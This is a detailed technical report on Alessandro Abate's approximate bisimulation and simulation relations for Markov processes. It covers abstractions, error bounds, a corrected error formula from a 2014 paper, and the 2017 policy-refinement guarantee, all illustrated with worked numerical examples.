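# Alessandro Abate's approximate similarity and bisimulation relations for Markov processes

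## Markov processes, abstractions and exact bisimulation

A Markov process is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state and, if there is one, the chosen action. Engineers use Markov processes to model heating systems, air traffic and chemical plants, but a model detailed enough to be trusted is often too big to compute with. Since the late 2000s, Alessandro Abate, who works on verification and control at the University of Oxford, has studied how to compute with a simpler process instead. The detailed model is called the concrete model, and the simpler one is its abstraction. Abate's approximate similarity and bisimulation relations specify how closely the two must match, and therefore how much of a guarantee proved on the abstraction still holds for the concrete model.

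### The safety problem

In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2008), Abate, Prandini and colleagues studied how to keep two rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for 600 minutes when only one heater can run at a time. The controller acts every ten minutes, for a total of 60 steps. When both rooms are at 20 °C and it is 6 °C outside, the first room loses about 0.23 °C in a step if its heater is off and gains about 0.57 °C if it is on. Each step also adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.24 °C. A command to change mode works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1, and otherwise puts the system in the wrong mode.

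The transition kernel gives, for each state s and action u, the probability T(A | s, u) that the next state falls in the set A. It assigns probabilities to sets because the chance of landing on exactly 19.3 °C is zero. A policy is a rule that selects actions, possibly using the process's history, and a Markov policy uses only the present state and the time.

Under a given Markov policy, the probability of staying safe follows from working backwards. At the last step, N, it is 1 inside the safe set and 0 outside. At any earlier step k it is 0 outside the safe set, and inside it is

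V_k(s) = ∫ V_{k+1}(s′) T(ds′ | s, u),

the average of the next step's value over all the places where the process might land. Choosing at every state the action that makes this integral largest gives the safest policy, provided a largest value exists (with finitely many actions it always does). So the theory is complete, and yet there is no formula for the answer. Each V_k is a function on a continuum, and a computer can store only finitely many of its values.

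Abate and colleagues computed the recursion numerically for two rooms and found starting temperatures from which the best policy keeps both rooms safe with probability 0.97. But a grid with 100 cells per room has 10,000 cells for two rooms and ten billion for five. Using such a grid also replaces the original process with one that has finitely many states, so we need to know how much the answers for the two processes can differ.

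Computer scientists developed almost the same kind of model, the labelled Markov process (LMP). An LMP is a Markov process on a possibly uncountable state space with a finite set of actions, called labels, that it may accept or reject. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Labelled Markov Processes via Finite Approximate Bisimulations*, Abate, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2014) distinguish two meanings of rejection. The process may stop, as a vending machine does when it rejects a button, or a default action may take over. A model of a room's temperature needs a default action, such as "heater off", because the temperature keeps changing whatever the thermostat does.

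Models may also have outputs, which are the quantities that an observer sees or that appear in a specification. A general Markov decision process (gMDP) is a controlled process with a possibly uncountable state space and a distance between outputs.

### Exact bisimulation

The strictest test of whether one model can replace another is probabilistic bisimulation. Larsen and Skou defined it in 1991 for chains with discrete states, adapting an older idea of Kemeny and Snell about which states of a Markov chain one may lump together. Sort the states into classes. The sorting is a bisimulation if any two states in the same class agree on the basic facts of interest, such as "too cold" (confusingly, many authors call these labels as well), and if for every action u and every class C

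T(C | s₁, u) = T(C | s₂, u).

Two bisimilar states must have the same total probability of moving into each class C, but they may distribute that probability differently among the members of C. The definition is circular, because the classes depend on probabilities that can only be compared once the classes are known. On a finite chain, an algorithm can get around this by starting with a coarse partition and splitting classes until nothing changes.

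Bisimulation is harder to work with when the state space is continuous. Blute, Desharnais and colleagues (1997), in *Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, extended the definition to continuous states, and they needed what they believed to be a new result in probability theory to prove that bisimilarity is an equivalence relation. Their examples show that exact bisimulation can simplify some systems greatly and others very little. In one example, a point on the plane makes a Gaussian jump along one axis under action a and along the other under action b. Both actions are always available and an observer sees only the actions, so this system with uncountably many states is bisimilar to a system with one state.

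Their other example is a gas tank whose state is its pressure. The environment can measure the pressure, inject gas unless the pressure is too high, or pump gas out unless it is too low. The natural three-state model (low, middle, high) is not bisimilar to the tank except under very special dynamics, because the chance of moving from "middle" to "high" depends on where in the middle the pressure is. Most physical systems are more like the tank than the jumping point in this respect.

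Larsen and Skou showed that bisimilar processes give the same results on every test in a natural class, and Desharnais, Edalat and Panangaden proved a logical counterpart for continuous states. Two systems are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas in a logic summarized in *Approximating Labelled Markov Processes* (Panangaden, 2008). The logic needs only "true", "and", and a construction stating that action a leads, with probability greater than q, to states where a given formula holds. Merging bisimilar states therefore does not change which formulas hold, and verification tools for finite models routinely merge them.

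### Why exact equality breaks

Abate (2011), in *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes*, a survey that appeared in print in 2013, has an example small enough to check by hand. Two processes follow

X₁(k+1) = 0.4 · X₁(k) · w₁(k) and X₂(k+1) = 0.3 · X₂(k) · w₂(k),

where w₁ and w₂ are independent standard normal noise. Start either process anywhere except zero. The noise is positive or negative with equal probability, so the next value is positive with probability 0.5, whatever the constant and whatever the present value. Grouping states by sign is therefore a bisimulation between the two. (A process at exactly zero stays there, so zero needs a class of its own, a detail that Abate passes over.)

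The relation covers only signs, so a guarantee about signs transfers exactly between the two processes. Guarantees about size don't transfer, because from a present value of 1, the next value is more than 0.5 from zero with probability 0.21 in the first process and 0.10 in the second.

If w₁ has a mean of 0.05 instead of zero, the first process is positive at the next step with probability about 0.52 from a positive value and about 0.48 from a negative one. For the second process, both probabilities are still 0.5. An engineer would not notice the change, but the sign grouping is no longer a bisimulation. Since people estimate noise parameters from data, exact matches of this kind are mostly due to rounding.

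Whether a mismatch of 0.02 is safe to ignore depends on the time horizon. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) compares a state that the process never leaves with one that it leaves with some small probability at each step. If that probability is zero, the states are bisimilar. If it is 0.001, the process has a probability of about 0.06 of leaving the second state within 60 steps, which is tolerable, but given unlimited time it leaves with probability 1. The standard behavioural distance, which ranges from 0 (bisimilar) to 1, jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the leaving probability is positive.

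As a remedy, Fatmi and colleagues propose a stricter relation, robust bisimilarity. It requires a way of running two states side by side, each with its own probabilities, that brings them to the same state with probability 1. In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi and Kiefer (2026) proved that two states are robustly bisimilar if and only if their distance stays small under every small enough change to the probabilities. These results show which merges are safe in finite chains, but they don't produce abstractions of processes like the gas tank, where exact bisimulation has little to offer.

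### Two ways to measure closeness

The alternative to exact bisimulation is to measure the mismatch between states instead of requiring equality. Papers in this field use the same Greek letters for different things, so this report uses ε for the output error, the largest distance allowed between the outputs of two related states; δ for the probability error, the largest mismatch allowed in one step's transition probabilities; and d for the diameter of a cell in a partitioned state space. Abate sorts the known measures of mismatch into two families.

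The first family compares kernels. It keeps the definition of bisimulation but lets the two probabilities differ by up to δ. Abate and his co-authors used this idea in 2014 to build finite approximations of LMPs. In the sign example, the relation satisfies the relaxed definition with δ = 0.02. To relate this one-step error to long-run behaviour, Abate adapts a result of Desharnais and colleagues that bounds a discounted distance between processes, in which each further step is weighted by another factor of c. The distance is below kδ, where k is the largest value of n·cⁿ. For c = 0.9, k is about 3.5, so a δ of 0.02 gives a distance below 0.07. As c approaches 1, k grows without limit and the bound becomes uninformative, which is unavoidable because of the state that the process almost never leaves.

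Comparing kernels requires no stability and no distance between states, but ignoring distance is also a weakness. If one room moves to exactly 20 °C, another moves to exactly 20.001 °C, and a class boundary lies between them, the kernels differ by 1, the largest possible value, although the temperatures differ by only a thousandth of a degree. Computational methods were also limited when Abate wrote. Algorithms existed for finite chains, but there were only a few constructions for continuous states, and nobody had properly tested how they scale.

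The second family compares trajectories. Julius and Pappas (2009), in *Approximations of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, introduced its main tool, the stochastic bisimulation function. For two processes without inputs, this is a non-negative function φ of the pair of states with two properties. It is never smaller than the squared distance between the two outputs, and its expected value never grows from one step to the next. If x₁ and x₂ are the starting states, then

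P(the squared output distance ever reaches r) ≤ φ(x₁, x₂) / r.

If the process is stopped when φ first reaches r, the expected value of φ at that moment is at most its starting value and at least r times the probability of reaching r. Dividing by r shows that this probability is at most the starting value of φ divided by r. The same bound holds for the squared distance, which can't reach r unless φ does.

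For the two processes with constants 0.4 and 0.3, the function φ = 2(x₁² + x₂²) works because it is at least (x₁ − x₂)² and its expected value after one step, 2(0.16x₁² + 0.09x₂²), is smaller than its current value. If both processes start at 0.1, φ starts at 0.04, so the probability that their values ever differ by 1 or more is at most 0.04. The mean of 0.05 that broke the sign relation only changes 0.16 to 0.1604, so the same φ gives the same bound.

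In one example, Abate mistakenly offers the squared distance itself, which would be a tighter choice. This fails because when both processes start from the same non-zero value, the distance is zero, and independent noise then makes it grow.

Julius and Pappas used the bound to transfer safety results from one model to the other. Suppose the temperature in an abstraction of a heated room stays between 18 and 21.5 °C with probability 0.95, and φ is 0.01 at the start. A margin of half a degree corresponds to r = 0.25, so the temperature in the concrete model stays between 17.5 and 22 °C with probability at least 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91. A wider margin would reduce the 0.04 subtracted, but the abstraction would have to stay within a narrower range to guarantee the same range for the concrete model.

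Finding φ is the hard part. For linear models without inputs, the search over quadratic functions reduces to a set of matrix inequalities that standard software solves. For some nonlinear models, Abate had given a contractivity condition that yields φ directly. It requires, roughly, that the dynamics pull nearby trajectories together faster than the noise drives them apart. Both approaches rely on some form of stability, and the method doesn't work without it. For example, two copies of the same random walk with independent noise have identical kernels, but they wander arbitrarily far apart with probability 1, so no φ can give a useful bound.

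*Performance assessment and design of abstracted models for stochastic hybrid systems* (2014) points out that even where φ exists, the true probability may be far below φ/r. One can instead estimate the distance by simulating many pairs of trajectories, discarding a chosen fraction with the largest gaps, and taking the largest gap that remains. This method needs no assumptions about the dynamics, but its guarantee holds only up to a confidence level and over a finite horizon. In 2011 there was no version for processes with controls.

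Controls also complicate bisimulation functions, and Abate traces this to a difference in what an action means. In the LMP tradition the environment imposes the label, so both models receive the same one and must respond alike. In control theory a designer chooses the action, so each action in one model only needs some action in the other, possibly a different one, that keeps φ from growing in expectation. This condition is looser, since the two models need not even have the same set of actions. But it turns the search for φ into a game in which one side picks an action and the other responds, and Julius and Pappas found that game so hard that they dropped inputs from their computations. For systems where a designer chooses the action, such as a heater setting, Abate and his co-authors built a relation in 2017 that allows an output error and a probability error at once.

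## Finite approximations of labelled Markov processes

Comparing kernels gives a direct way to build an abstraction. In 2014, Abate and colleagues described how to cut the state space of an LMP into finitely many cells and check the resulting model with PRISM, a program that computes probabilities and best policies for finite Markov models. The construction is simple and the idea behind its guarantee is sound, but the printed error formula is wrong and can give values far below the true error.

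### Completing the model

In an LMP, the probabilities of all the possible next states may add up to less than 1. Their total is the probability that the process accepts the action, and the rest is the probability that it rejects it. One example from Abate and colleagues is a vending machine that stores a number s and accepts a button press with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If it accepts button u, it raises or lowers s by u with equal probability. If it rejects the button, it stops. Another example is a heated room, which is less likely to accept a heater setting when the room is warmer or the setting is higher. After a rejection, it uses a default action, which may be the last setting that worked.

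A Markov decision process has no rejections, because the probabilities for every action add up to 1. To turn an LMP into one, we have to assign the missing probability to something. If S is the whole state space and ū is the default action, the completed kernel is

T(A | s, u) + (1 − T(S | s, u)) · T(A | s, ū).

For the vending machine, ū leads to an extra state that the process never leaves. For the room, ū has its own heating dynamics, and once the room rejects an action, the default stays in force until the end of the time horizon. Abate and colleagues say that the room needs no extra state, but the model has to record that a rejection has happened, and the temperature alone doesn't do that.

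### Approximate bisimulation

Let R be a relation between states. A set of states is closed under R if it contains every state that is related to one of its members. R is an approximate bisimulation with error δ if any two related states s₁ and s₂ agree on the basic facts and on rewards (numbers that the model collects as it runs, such as time spent in a safe range), and if for every action u and every closed set A

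|T(A | s₁, u) − T(A | s₂, u)| ≤ δ.

If R relates the states that share a cell of a partition, the closed sets are exactly the unions of cells. To compare two models, one takes the disjoint union of their state spaces and applies the same definition there.

Exact bisimilarity is transitive, but approximate bisimilarity isn't, because small errors add up. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a sequence of states in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*. Suppose the states are numbered 0 to 100, and state i moves to a goal with probability i/100 and to a dead end otherwise. Neighbouring states are then approximately bisimilar with δ = 0.01. But state 0 never reaches the goal and state 100 always does, so those two differ by 1.

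### Building the finite model

Abate and colleagues cut the state space into cells S₁, …, S_Q, so that all the states in a cell share the same basic facts and rewards. They pick one state sᵢ from each cell and read off its probability of moving into every cell:

p_u(i, j) = T(S_j | sᵢ, u).

This gives one matrix for each action, and together the matrices define a finite model in which every state behaves like the chosen state of its cell.

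How much this distorts the process depends on how quickly the kernel changes from one state to the next. Abate and colleagues assume that the kernel has a density t(x | s, u) and that there is a number k(u), called a Lipschitz constant, for which

|t(x | s, u) − t(x | s′, u)| ≤ k(u) · ‖s − s′‖.

Two states in a cell of diameter d therefore have densities that differ by at most k(u) · d at any point x. Integrating this bound over a cell S_j shows that the probabilities of moving there from the two states differ by at most k(u) · d times the volume of S_j. Smaller cells reduce the error but require a larger matrix.

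The error δ applies to one step, and a transfer bound extends it to K steps. For every policy on one model, there is a policy on the other such that the probabilities of a property over K steps differ by at most δK. Typical properties are "stay in the safe set for K steps" and "reach the target within K steps without leaving the safe set". The best achievable probabilities in the two models also differ by at most δK, so PRISM's result for the finite model holds for the concrete model to within δK. With δ = 0.001 and 60 steps, this margin is 0.06.

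For a partition into cells, the argument is by induction on the number of steps K. Suppose that, for any two states in the same cell, the probabilities of events over the last K − 1 steps differ by at most δ(K − 1). The first-step probabilities of two such states differ by at most δ on every union of cells, so the first step adds at most δ, which gives a total of at most δK. The one-step bound must hold on unions because most events of interest, such as "still safe", cover many cells.

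### The error in the printed formula

The formula that Abate and colleagues print for δ is the largest value, over all actions u and all cells Sᵢ, of

volume(Sᵢ) × k(u) × diameter(Sᵢ).

This covers one landing cell at a time, and the proof treats every closed set as if it contained only one cell. When the mismatches for single cells all have the same sign, the mismatch for their union is their sum. (If cells have unequal sizes, the volume should also come from the cell where the process lands and the diameter from the cell it leaves.)

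The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the next state is 0.5s plus standard Gaussian noise, and the process is restricted to the interval [0, 1], so any probability of landing outside counts as leaving. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2015), in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process*, find Lipschitz constants by maximizing the derivative of the density. This gives 0.242 for standard Gaussian noise, and the factor 0.5 halves it, so k is about 0.121.

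With 100 equal cells, each cell has a volume and a diameter of 0.01, so the printed formula gives δ = 0.01 × 0.121 × 0.01, or about 0.000012. The chance of staying in [0, 1] for one step is 0.34134 from s = 0 and 0.34213 from s = 0.01, the two ends of the first cell. The difference is about 0.00078, or 65 times this δ, so the transfer bound with this δ already fails for a single step.

The fix is to use the volume of the whole region instead of one cell. In the example, this gives 1 × 0.121 × 0.01 = 0.00121, which is above 0.00078, as it should be.

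The gap also widens as the grid gets finer. Halving the cell width halves the true mismatch, but it divides the printed value by four in one dimension and by more in higher dimensions. An engineer who wants a total error of 0.01 over ten steps needs δ = 0.001. The printed formula gives 11 cells for this, while the corrected formula gives 121. With 11 cells, the chance of staying in [0, 1] for one step differs by about 0.007 between the ends of the first cell, which is seven times the allowed δ.

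Abate's other papers use the whole region. *FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) describes a software tool that builds such abstractions. The one-step error of these abstractions is the Lipschitz constant times the largest cell diameter times the volume of the entire state space. The tool can also use a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of cells and add up the contributions of all the landing cells, which gives a smaller error than one global constant.

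Bian and Abate (2017) in effect published a correction in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*. They require the mismatch to be at most δ for every union of cells, and their formula contains the volume of the whole region. It also contains a factor of ½, which is valid only if no probability leaves the region. In the example above, about two thirds of the probability leaves [0, 1], and the formula would give 0.0006, which is again too small.

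In an appendix to *Verification of General Markov Decision Processes by Approximate Similarity Relations*, Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2017) avoid volumes by integrating the absolute difference between the two densities over the whole state space. For one-dimensional Gaussian noise, the integral is at most about 0.8 times the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. The means in the example are at most 0.005 apart within a cell, so the integral is at most 0.0040. This bound is worse than 0.00121, but it doesn't grow with the region, so it would be the better one if the interval were more than about 3.3 units long and the cells were still 0.01 wide.

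### Which relations the transfer bound covers

Even with a correct δ, the transfer bound doesn't hold for every relation that satisfies the definition. Bian and Abate show this with a model that amounts to the ladder plus two new states, one that always moves to the top rung and one that always moves to the bottom rung. The relation pairs the two new states with each other and each rung with its neighbours, so any closed set that contains one rung contains the whole ladder. Both new states move into the ladder with probability 1, so they pass the test. But after two steps one is certain to have reached the goal and the other is in the dead end. Adding rungs makes δ as small as one likes, but the difference after two steps is still 1.

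Bian and Abate therefore use a stricter definition, which Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol introduced in 2008. For every measurable set A, closed or not, the probability that s₂ moves to a state related to some member of A must be at least the probability that s₁ moves into A, minus δ. The two new states fail this test because the top rung is related only to itself and the rung below it, and the second state moves to neither.

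Under the stricter definition, the probability of any event that depends on the basic facts observed over K steps differs by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^K.

Roughly, the two processes can move to related states with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, so they can stay related for all K steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^K. The probability that they fail to do so is then at most 1 − (1 − δ)^K, which is never larger than δK. For δ = 0.00121, this bound is 0.114 after 100 steps, where δK is 0.121. After 1,000 steps it is 0.70, while δK is above 1 and useless as a bound.

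The bound also limits how well an observer can tell two related states apart. Suppose a fair coin picks one of the two and the observer sees the basic facts over 100 steps. With δ = 0.00121, the observer can identify the right state with probability at most 0.557.

Bian and Abate prove that no smaller bound holds for all related pairs, using a state that never reaches a goal and a state that reaches it with probability δ at each step. For a particular pair, though, the bound can be far too large. In one of their examples, a process makes a random choice at its first step that becomes visible at the second, while another process makes the same choice at the second step. An observer sees the same thing from both, but the starting states are not related for any δ below ½.

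Spork and colleagues showed that every relation satisfying the stricter definition also satisfies the closed-set definition. The converse fails in general but holds for transitive relations. Sharing a cell is a transitive relation, so the 2014 construction has a valid transfer bound, provided δ covers unions of cells. These results are about chains without actions, but Bian and Abate note that theirs extend to models with actions if the condition holds for every action.

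Transitivity makes relations harder to find. Spork and colleagues proved that deciding whether some transitive relation with error δ links two given finite chains is NP-complete, so probably no fast algorithm exists. Without transitivity, an algorithm can decide this in time proportional to at most the seventh power of the number of states. However, the grid construction only requires checking one given partition, which is fast.

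They also found that approximately bisimilar chains may be far from any exactly bisimilar pair. For every positive δ up to ¼, there are two chains related with error δ that cannot be made exactly bisimilar by changing the transition probabilities at each state by at most ¼ in total. A small δ limits what an observer can notice over a short time, but the two models may still differ by more than rounding.

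The bound 1 − (1 − δ)^K approaches 1 as K grows, so it doesn't help with goals that have no deadline. Spork and colleagues discuss an alternative from Haesaert's work on policies. The probabilities of ever reaching the goal differ by at most δ times the expected number of steps until the process either reaches the goal or enters a state from which it can't. States from which the goal is unreachable must have their own basic fact, so that the relation never pairs one with a state from which the goal is reachable. Spork and colleagues give an example in which the difference equals this bound.

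### Two case studies

Bian and Abate tried their method on a model of the weather at a resort. The state records whether it rained today and how humid the air is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rain makes rain more likely the next day but tends to lower the humidity. The density is discontinuous and has no Lipschitz constant, so they bounded the mismatch between states in a cell directly. With 1,000 humidity cells, δ is 0.001. Starting from a dry day with humidity 0.5, the finite model gives a probability of 0.365437 for two rainy days in a row within the next three days, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact value, which can be computed for this simple model, is 0.365845, so the actual error is about 0.0004, roughly a seventh of the guarantee.

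The heating study by Abate and colleagues is closer to engineering practice, but it has no such check. Two adjacent rooms each have a heater, and a single control sets the heaters to a level from 0 (off) to 10 (full power). Both rooms start at 20 °C and should stay between 17.5 and 22.5 °C for up to 180 steps. Abate and colleagues divide this range into five one-degree bins and use PRISM to find the policies with the highest and lowest probability of staying in range.

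The best policy starts at full power, turns the heaters down as the rooms approach the upper limit, and turns them up again if the temperature drops. It is very likely to succeed over short horizons but less likely over longer ones, because a heater may fail at any step and nothing can then stop its room from cooling.

The worst policy never turns the heaters on. Running them constantly at full power eventually overheats the rooms, but this takes much longer than cooling. The probability that the rooms are still in range after ten minutes is 0.016 at full power and 1.68 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the heaters off.

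All these numbers describe the finite model, and Abate and colleagues state no δ for this grid. To guarantee an error below 0.05 over 180 steps, δ would have to be below 0.0003. A rough calculation suggests that the actual δ is about a thousand times larger. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 °C, as in their one-room example, the chance of being in a higher bin at the next step differs by about a third between the two ends of a one-degree bin. With a δ of that size, the error bound δK passes 1 within four steps. The ranking of the policies makes physical sense, but a one-degree grid can't support a figure as precise as 1.68 × 10⁻¹⁵.

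## The 2017 simulation relation and its guarantee for refined policies

An abstraction often changes a model's outputs as well as its probabilities. For example, an engineer may want to drop the noise from a heating model, because a deterministic model is much easier to plan with. The two models' transition kernels differ greatly, because the deterministic model moves to one exact temperature, which the noisy model has probability zero of reaching. The relation that Haesaert and colleagues defined in 2017 can still relate the two models, because it allows both an output error ε and a probability error δ. It also supports policy refinement, which turns a policy computed on the abstraction into one that runs on the concrete model.

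### Couplings

Suppose the concrete model moves to a₁, a₂ or a₃ with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the abstraction moves to b₁ or b₂ with probabilities 5/6 and 1/6. The relation pairs a₁ and a₂ with b₁, and a₃ with b₂.

A coupling is a joint distribution of the two next states whose marginals are the two models' own distributions. The coupling for this relation gives probability 1/2 to the pair (a₁, b₁), 1/3 to (a₂, b₁) and 1/6 to (a₃, b₂). The first two add up to 5/6, the abstraction's probability of b₁, and every pair that can occur is in the relation.

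Other couplings give a lower probability. For example, if the two models drew their next states independently, the pair would be in the relation with probability 13/18, or about 0.72. We can choose the best coupling because the abstraction exists only in a computer, so nothing physical determines how its random draws relate to those of the concrete process.

Now let the abstraction move to b₁ with probability 4/5 and to b₂ with probability 1/5. The concrete model still lands in a₁ or a₂ with probability 5/6, but b₁ can absorb only 4/5. At least 5/6 − 4/5 = 1/30 of the probability therefore has to go to unrelated pairs. This coupling loses exactly that much, in the pair (a₂, b₂):

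| | b₁ | b₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a₂ | 3/10 | 1/30 | 1/3 |
| a₃ | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Total | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

The smallest possible δ is 1/30. In general, a δ-lifting is a coupling that places the pair in the relation with probability at least 1 − δ. In *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, Haesaert and Soudjani (2018) describe δ as the amount of probability that cannot be coupled into the relation. Earlier work on finite and countable models used tables of weights like this one. In 2017, Haesaert and colleagues replaced the table with a probability measure on pairs of states, so the idea also works for a continuum of states.

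### The three conditions

From here on, index 1 refers to the abstraction and index 2 refers to the concrete model. An interface function takes the abstraction's action u₁ and the current states x₁ and x₂ of both models, and returns an action u₂ for the concrete model.

Suppose the abstraction follows x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + u₁ + e and the concrete model follows x₂′ = 0.9x₂ + u₂ + e, where the prime marks the next state and e is noise. The interface u₂ = u₁ − 0.4x₂ turns the concrete model into x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + u₁ + e, so equal states have equal transition kernels.

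An interface may also choose actions at random. If the abstraction's noise has variance 1.25 and the concrete model's noise has variance 1, the interface can match the abstraction exactly by adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 to the action. No interface works if the concrete model's noise has the larger variance, because an action chosen before the noise arrives can't reduce that variance.

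A relation R between the states of the two models is an (ε, δ) simulation relation if some interface function satisfies three conditions:

1. The outputs of any two related states x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart.
2. For any related x₁ and x₂ and any action u₁ of the abstraction, the distributions T₁(· | x₁, u₁) and T₂(· | x₂, u₂) have a coupling that places the next states in R with probability at least 1 − δ. Here u₂ is the action that the interface returns.
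3. The two models' initial distributions have a coupling that does the same for the initial states.

(The coupling in the second condition must also depend measurably on u₁, x₁ and x₂, or probabilities over whole runs might not exist.)

Because of the first condition, a small distance between states need not increase δ. For example, a relation that pairs temperatures up to 0.001 °C apart matches the rooms at 20 and 20.001 °C with δ = 0.

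The conditions require every action of the abstraction to have a counterpart in the concrete model, but the concrete model may have behavior that the abstraction lacks. If the same relation also satisfies the conditions with the roles swapped, the two models are approximately bisimilar.

### Refining a policy

The refined controller runs the abstraction in its memory. At the start, it observes the concrete state and draws an abstract state from the coupling of the initial distributions, conditional on the state that it observed. As long as the pair stays in the relation, it repeats four steps:

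1. The abstract policy picks an action u₁ for the abstract state x₁.
2. The interface translates u₁ into u₂, and the controller applies u₂ to the concrete process.
3. The concrete process moves, and the controller observes its new state x₂′.
4. The controller draws a new abstract state x₁′ from the coupling, conditional on x₂′.

If the new pair is outside the relation, the controller switches to a recovery policy for the rest of the run.

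In the fourth step, applied to the finite example, the controller always draws b₁ if the concrete process lands in a₁ and always draws b₂ if it lands in a₃. If the process lands in a₂, the controller draws b₁ with probability 9/10 and b₂ with probability 1/10, and drawing b₂ takes the pair out of the relation.

Drawing from the coupling gives the abstraction in the controller's memory exactly the distribution that it would have on its own. This is why the controller sometimes draws b₂, even though b₁ would keep the pair in the relation. If it always paired a₂ with b₁, the abstraction would visit b₁ with probability 5/6 instead of 4/5, and would no longer be the process for which the engineer computed the guarantee.

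When the same noise drives both models, the fourth step is often simple. The controller computes the noise value that acted on the concrete process and applies it to the abstraction. For example, two copies of a random walk that share noise and a starting point never separate, so the relation holds with ε = δ = 0.

The refined policy needs memory even if the abstract policy is Markov, because it must track the abstract state. Haesaert and colleagues call a policy with memory a control strategy and model it as a Markov process that takes the concrete state as its input.

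### The guarantee

Let A be an event that depends on the outputs at times 0 to N, such as "the temperature stays between 17.5 and 22 °C". The shrunk event A⁻ contains the output sequences that stay in A when each output changes by any amount up to ε. The enlarged event A⁺ contains all sequences that are within ε of some sequence in A at every time. With ε = 0.5, the temperature range is 18 to 21.5 °C in A⁻ and 17 to 22.5 °C in A⁺. For an event such as "reach the target", the target is smaller in A⁻ and larger in A⁺.

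The main theorem of Haesaert and colleagues states that if an (ε, δ) simulation relation exists, then every policy for the abstraction has a refined policy for the concrete model such that

P₁(A⁻) − γ ≤ P₂(A) ≤ P₁(A⁺) + γ, where γ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(N+1).

Here P₁ is the probability in the abstraction under its policy, and P₂ is the probability in the concrete model under the refined policy.

The constant γ bounds the probability that the pair ever leaves the relation. As in Bian and Abate's bound, the initial pair and each of the N transitions contribute a factor of 1 − δ, so the pair is in the relation at every time from 0 to N with probability at least (1 − δ)^(N+1).

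In those runs, the two outputs are never more than ε apart. If the abstract outputs are in A⁻, the concrete outputs must then be in A. So A⁻ can occur in the abstraction without A occurring in the concrete model only if the pair leaves the relation, which has probability at most γ. This gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows in the same way, because concrete outputs in A force the abstract outputs into A⁺. (One intermediate line of the published proof subtracts (1 − δ)^(N+1) where it should subtract γ, but the result is right.)

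The recovery policy doesn't appear in the bound. Haesaert and colleagues explain in the 2016 conference version that the argument relies only on runs in which the pair stays in the relation, so the bound holds whatever happens after the pair separates. A good recovery policy may still make many of the other runs succeed. The proof requires the abstraction to keep its own distribution after the separation, so the authors let an imaginary copy of it continue independently.

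The lower bound is the useful one for an engineer who wants a safe controller. One computes the best policy for A⁻ on the abstraction, refines it, and subtracts γ from the probability of A⁻ on the abstraction. The upper bound applies only to the refined policy, not to every policy on the concrete model. If the abstraction leaves out one of a building's two heaters, a concrete policy that uses both may exceed the upper bound. To limit what any concrete policy can achieve, one also needs a simulation relation in the other direction.

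If the initial states are fixed and related, as in Haesaert and Soudjani's version of the definition, the first factor in γ is 1 and only N factors remain. If δ = 0, then γ = 0 for every horizon, so output error alone causes no loss of probability, however long the process runs. For any positive δ, γ approaches 1 as N grows. The theorem covers every measurable event over a finite horizon, but in practice it suits short horizons. Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate (2017), in *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement*, describe the theorem as a result about bounded safety properties.

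### Trading one error for the other

The two errors are partly interchangeable, and Haesaert and colleagues show this by removing the noise from a model in two stages. In the process x′ = 0.5x + u + e, for example, the output is x and e is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The abstraction is the same process without noise.

The first stage replaces e with truncated noise, which has the distribution of e given that |e| ≤ r, for a chosen cutoff r. The two models are coupled through a single draw of e, which both use if |e| ≤ r. Otherwise, the original model still uses e, and the truncated model uses a fresh draw from the truncated distribution. Equal states therefore stay equal unless |e| > r, which gives ε = 0 and δ = P(|e| > r).

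The second stage drops the truncated noise and uses the same action in both models. If the states are a distance D apart, they are at most 0.5D + r apart one step later. A gap of at most 2r never grows beyond 2r, because 0.5 × 2r + r = 2r. This gives ε = 2r and δ = 0. More generally, if the dynamics shrink distances by a factor L below 1, a gap that starts at or below r/(1 − L) never exceeds that bound.

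Together, the stages relate the noisy model to the noiseless one with ε = 2r and δ = P(|e| > r). The last column of the table gives γ for ten factors, which is enough for ten steps from a known starting state:

| Cutoff r | ε | δ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3173 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0455 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0027 | 0.027 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.00006 | 0.0006 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.3 increases ε by half and makes γ about 14 times smaller. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. Suppose x starts at 0 and should stay between −0.5 and 0.5 for ten steps. With u = 0, the noiseless model stays at 0, so P₁(A⁻) = 1 as long as ε is at most 0.5. The largest cutoff that meets this condition is 0.25, which gives δ = 0.0124 and a guaranteed probability of 0.88. With a cutoff of 0.3, the shrunk range is empty, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

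With u = 0, the real process leaves the range with a probability of only about 0.0001. The guarantee is much weaker because the relation must allow for noise that pushes in the same direction at every step, with a size just below the cutoff.

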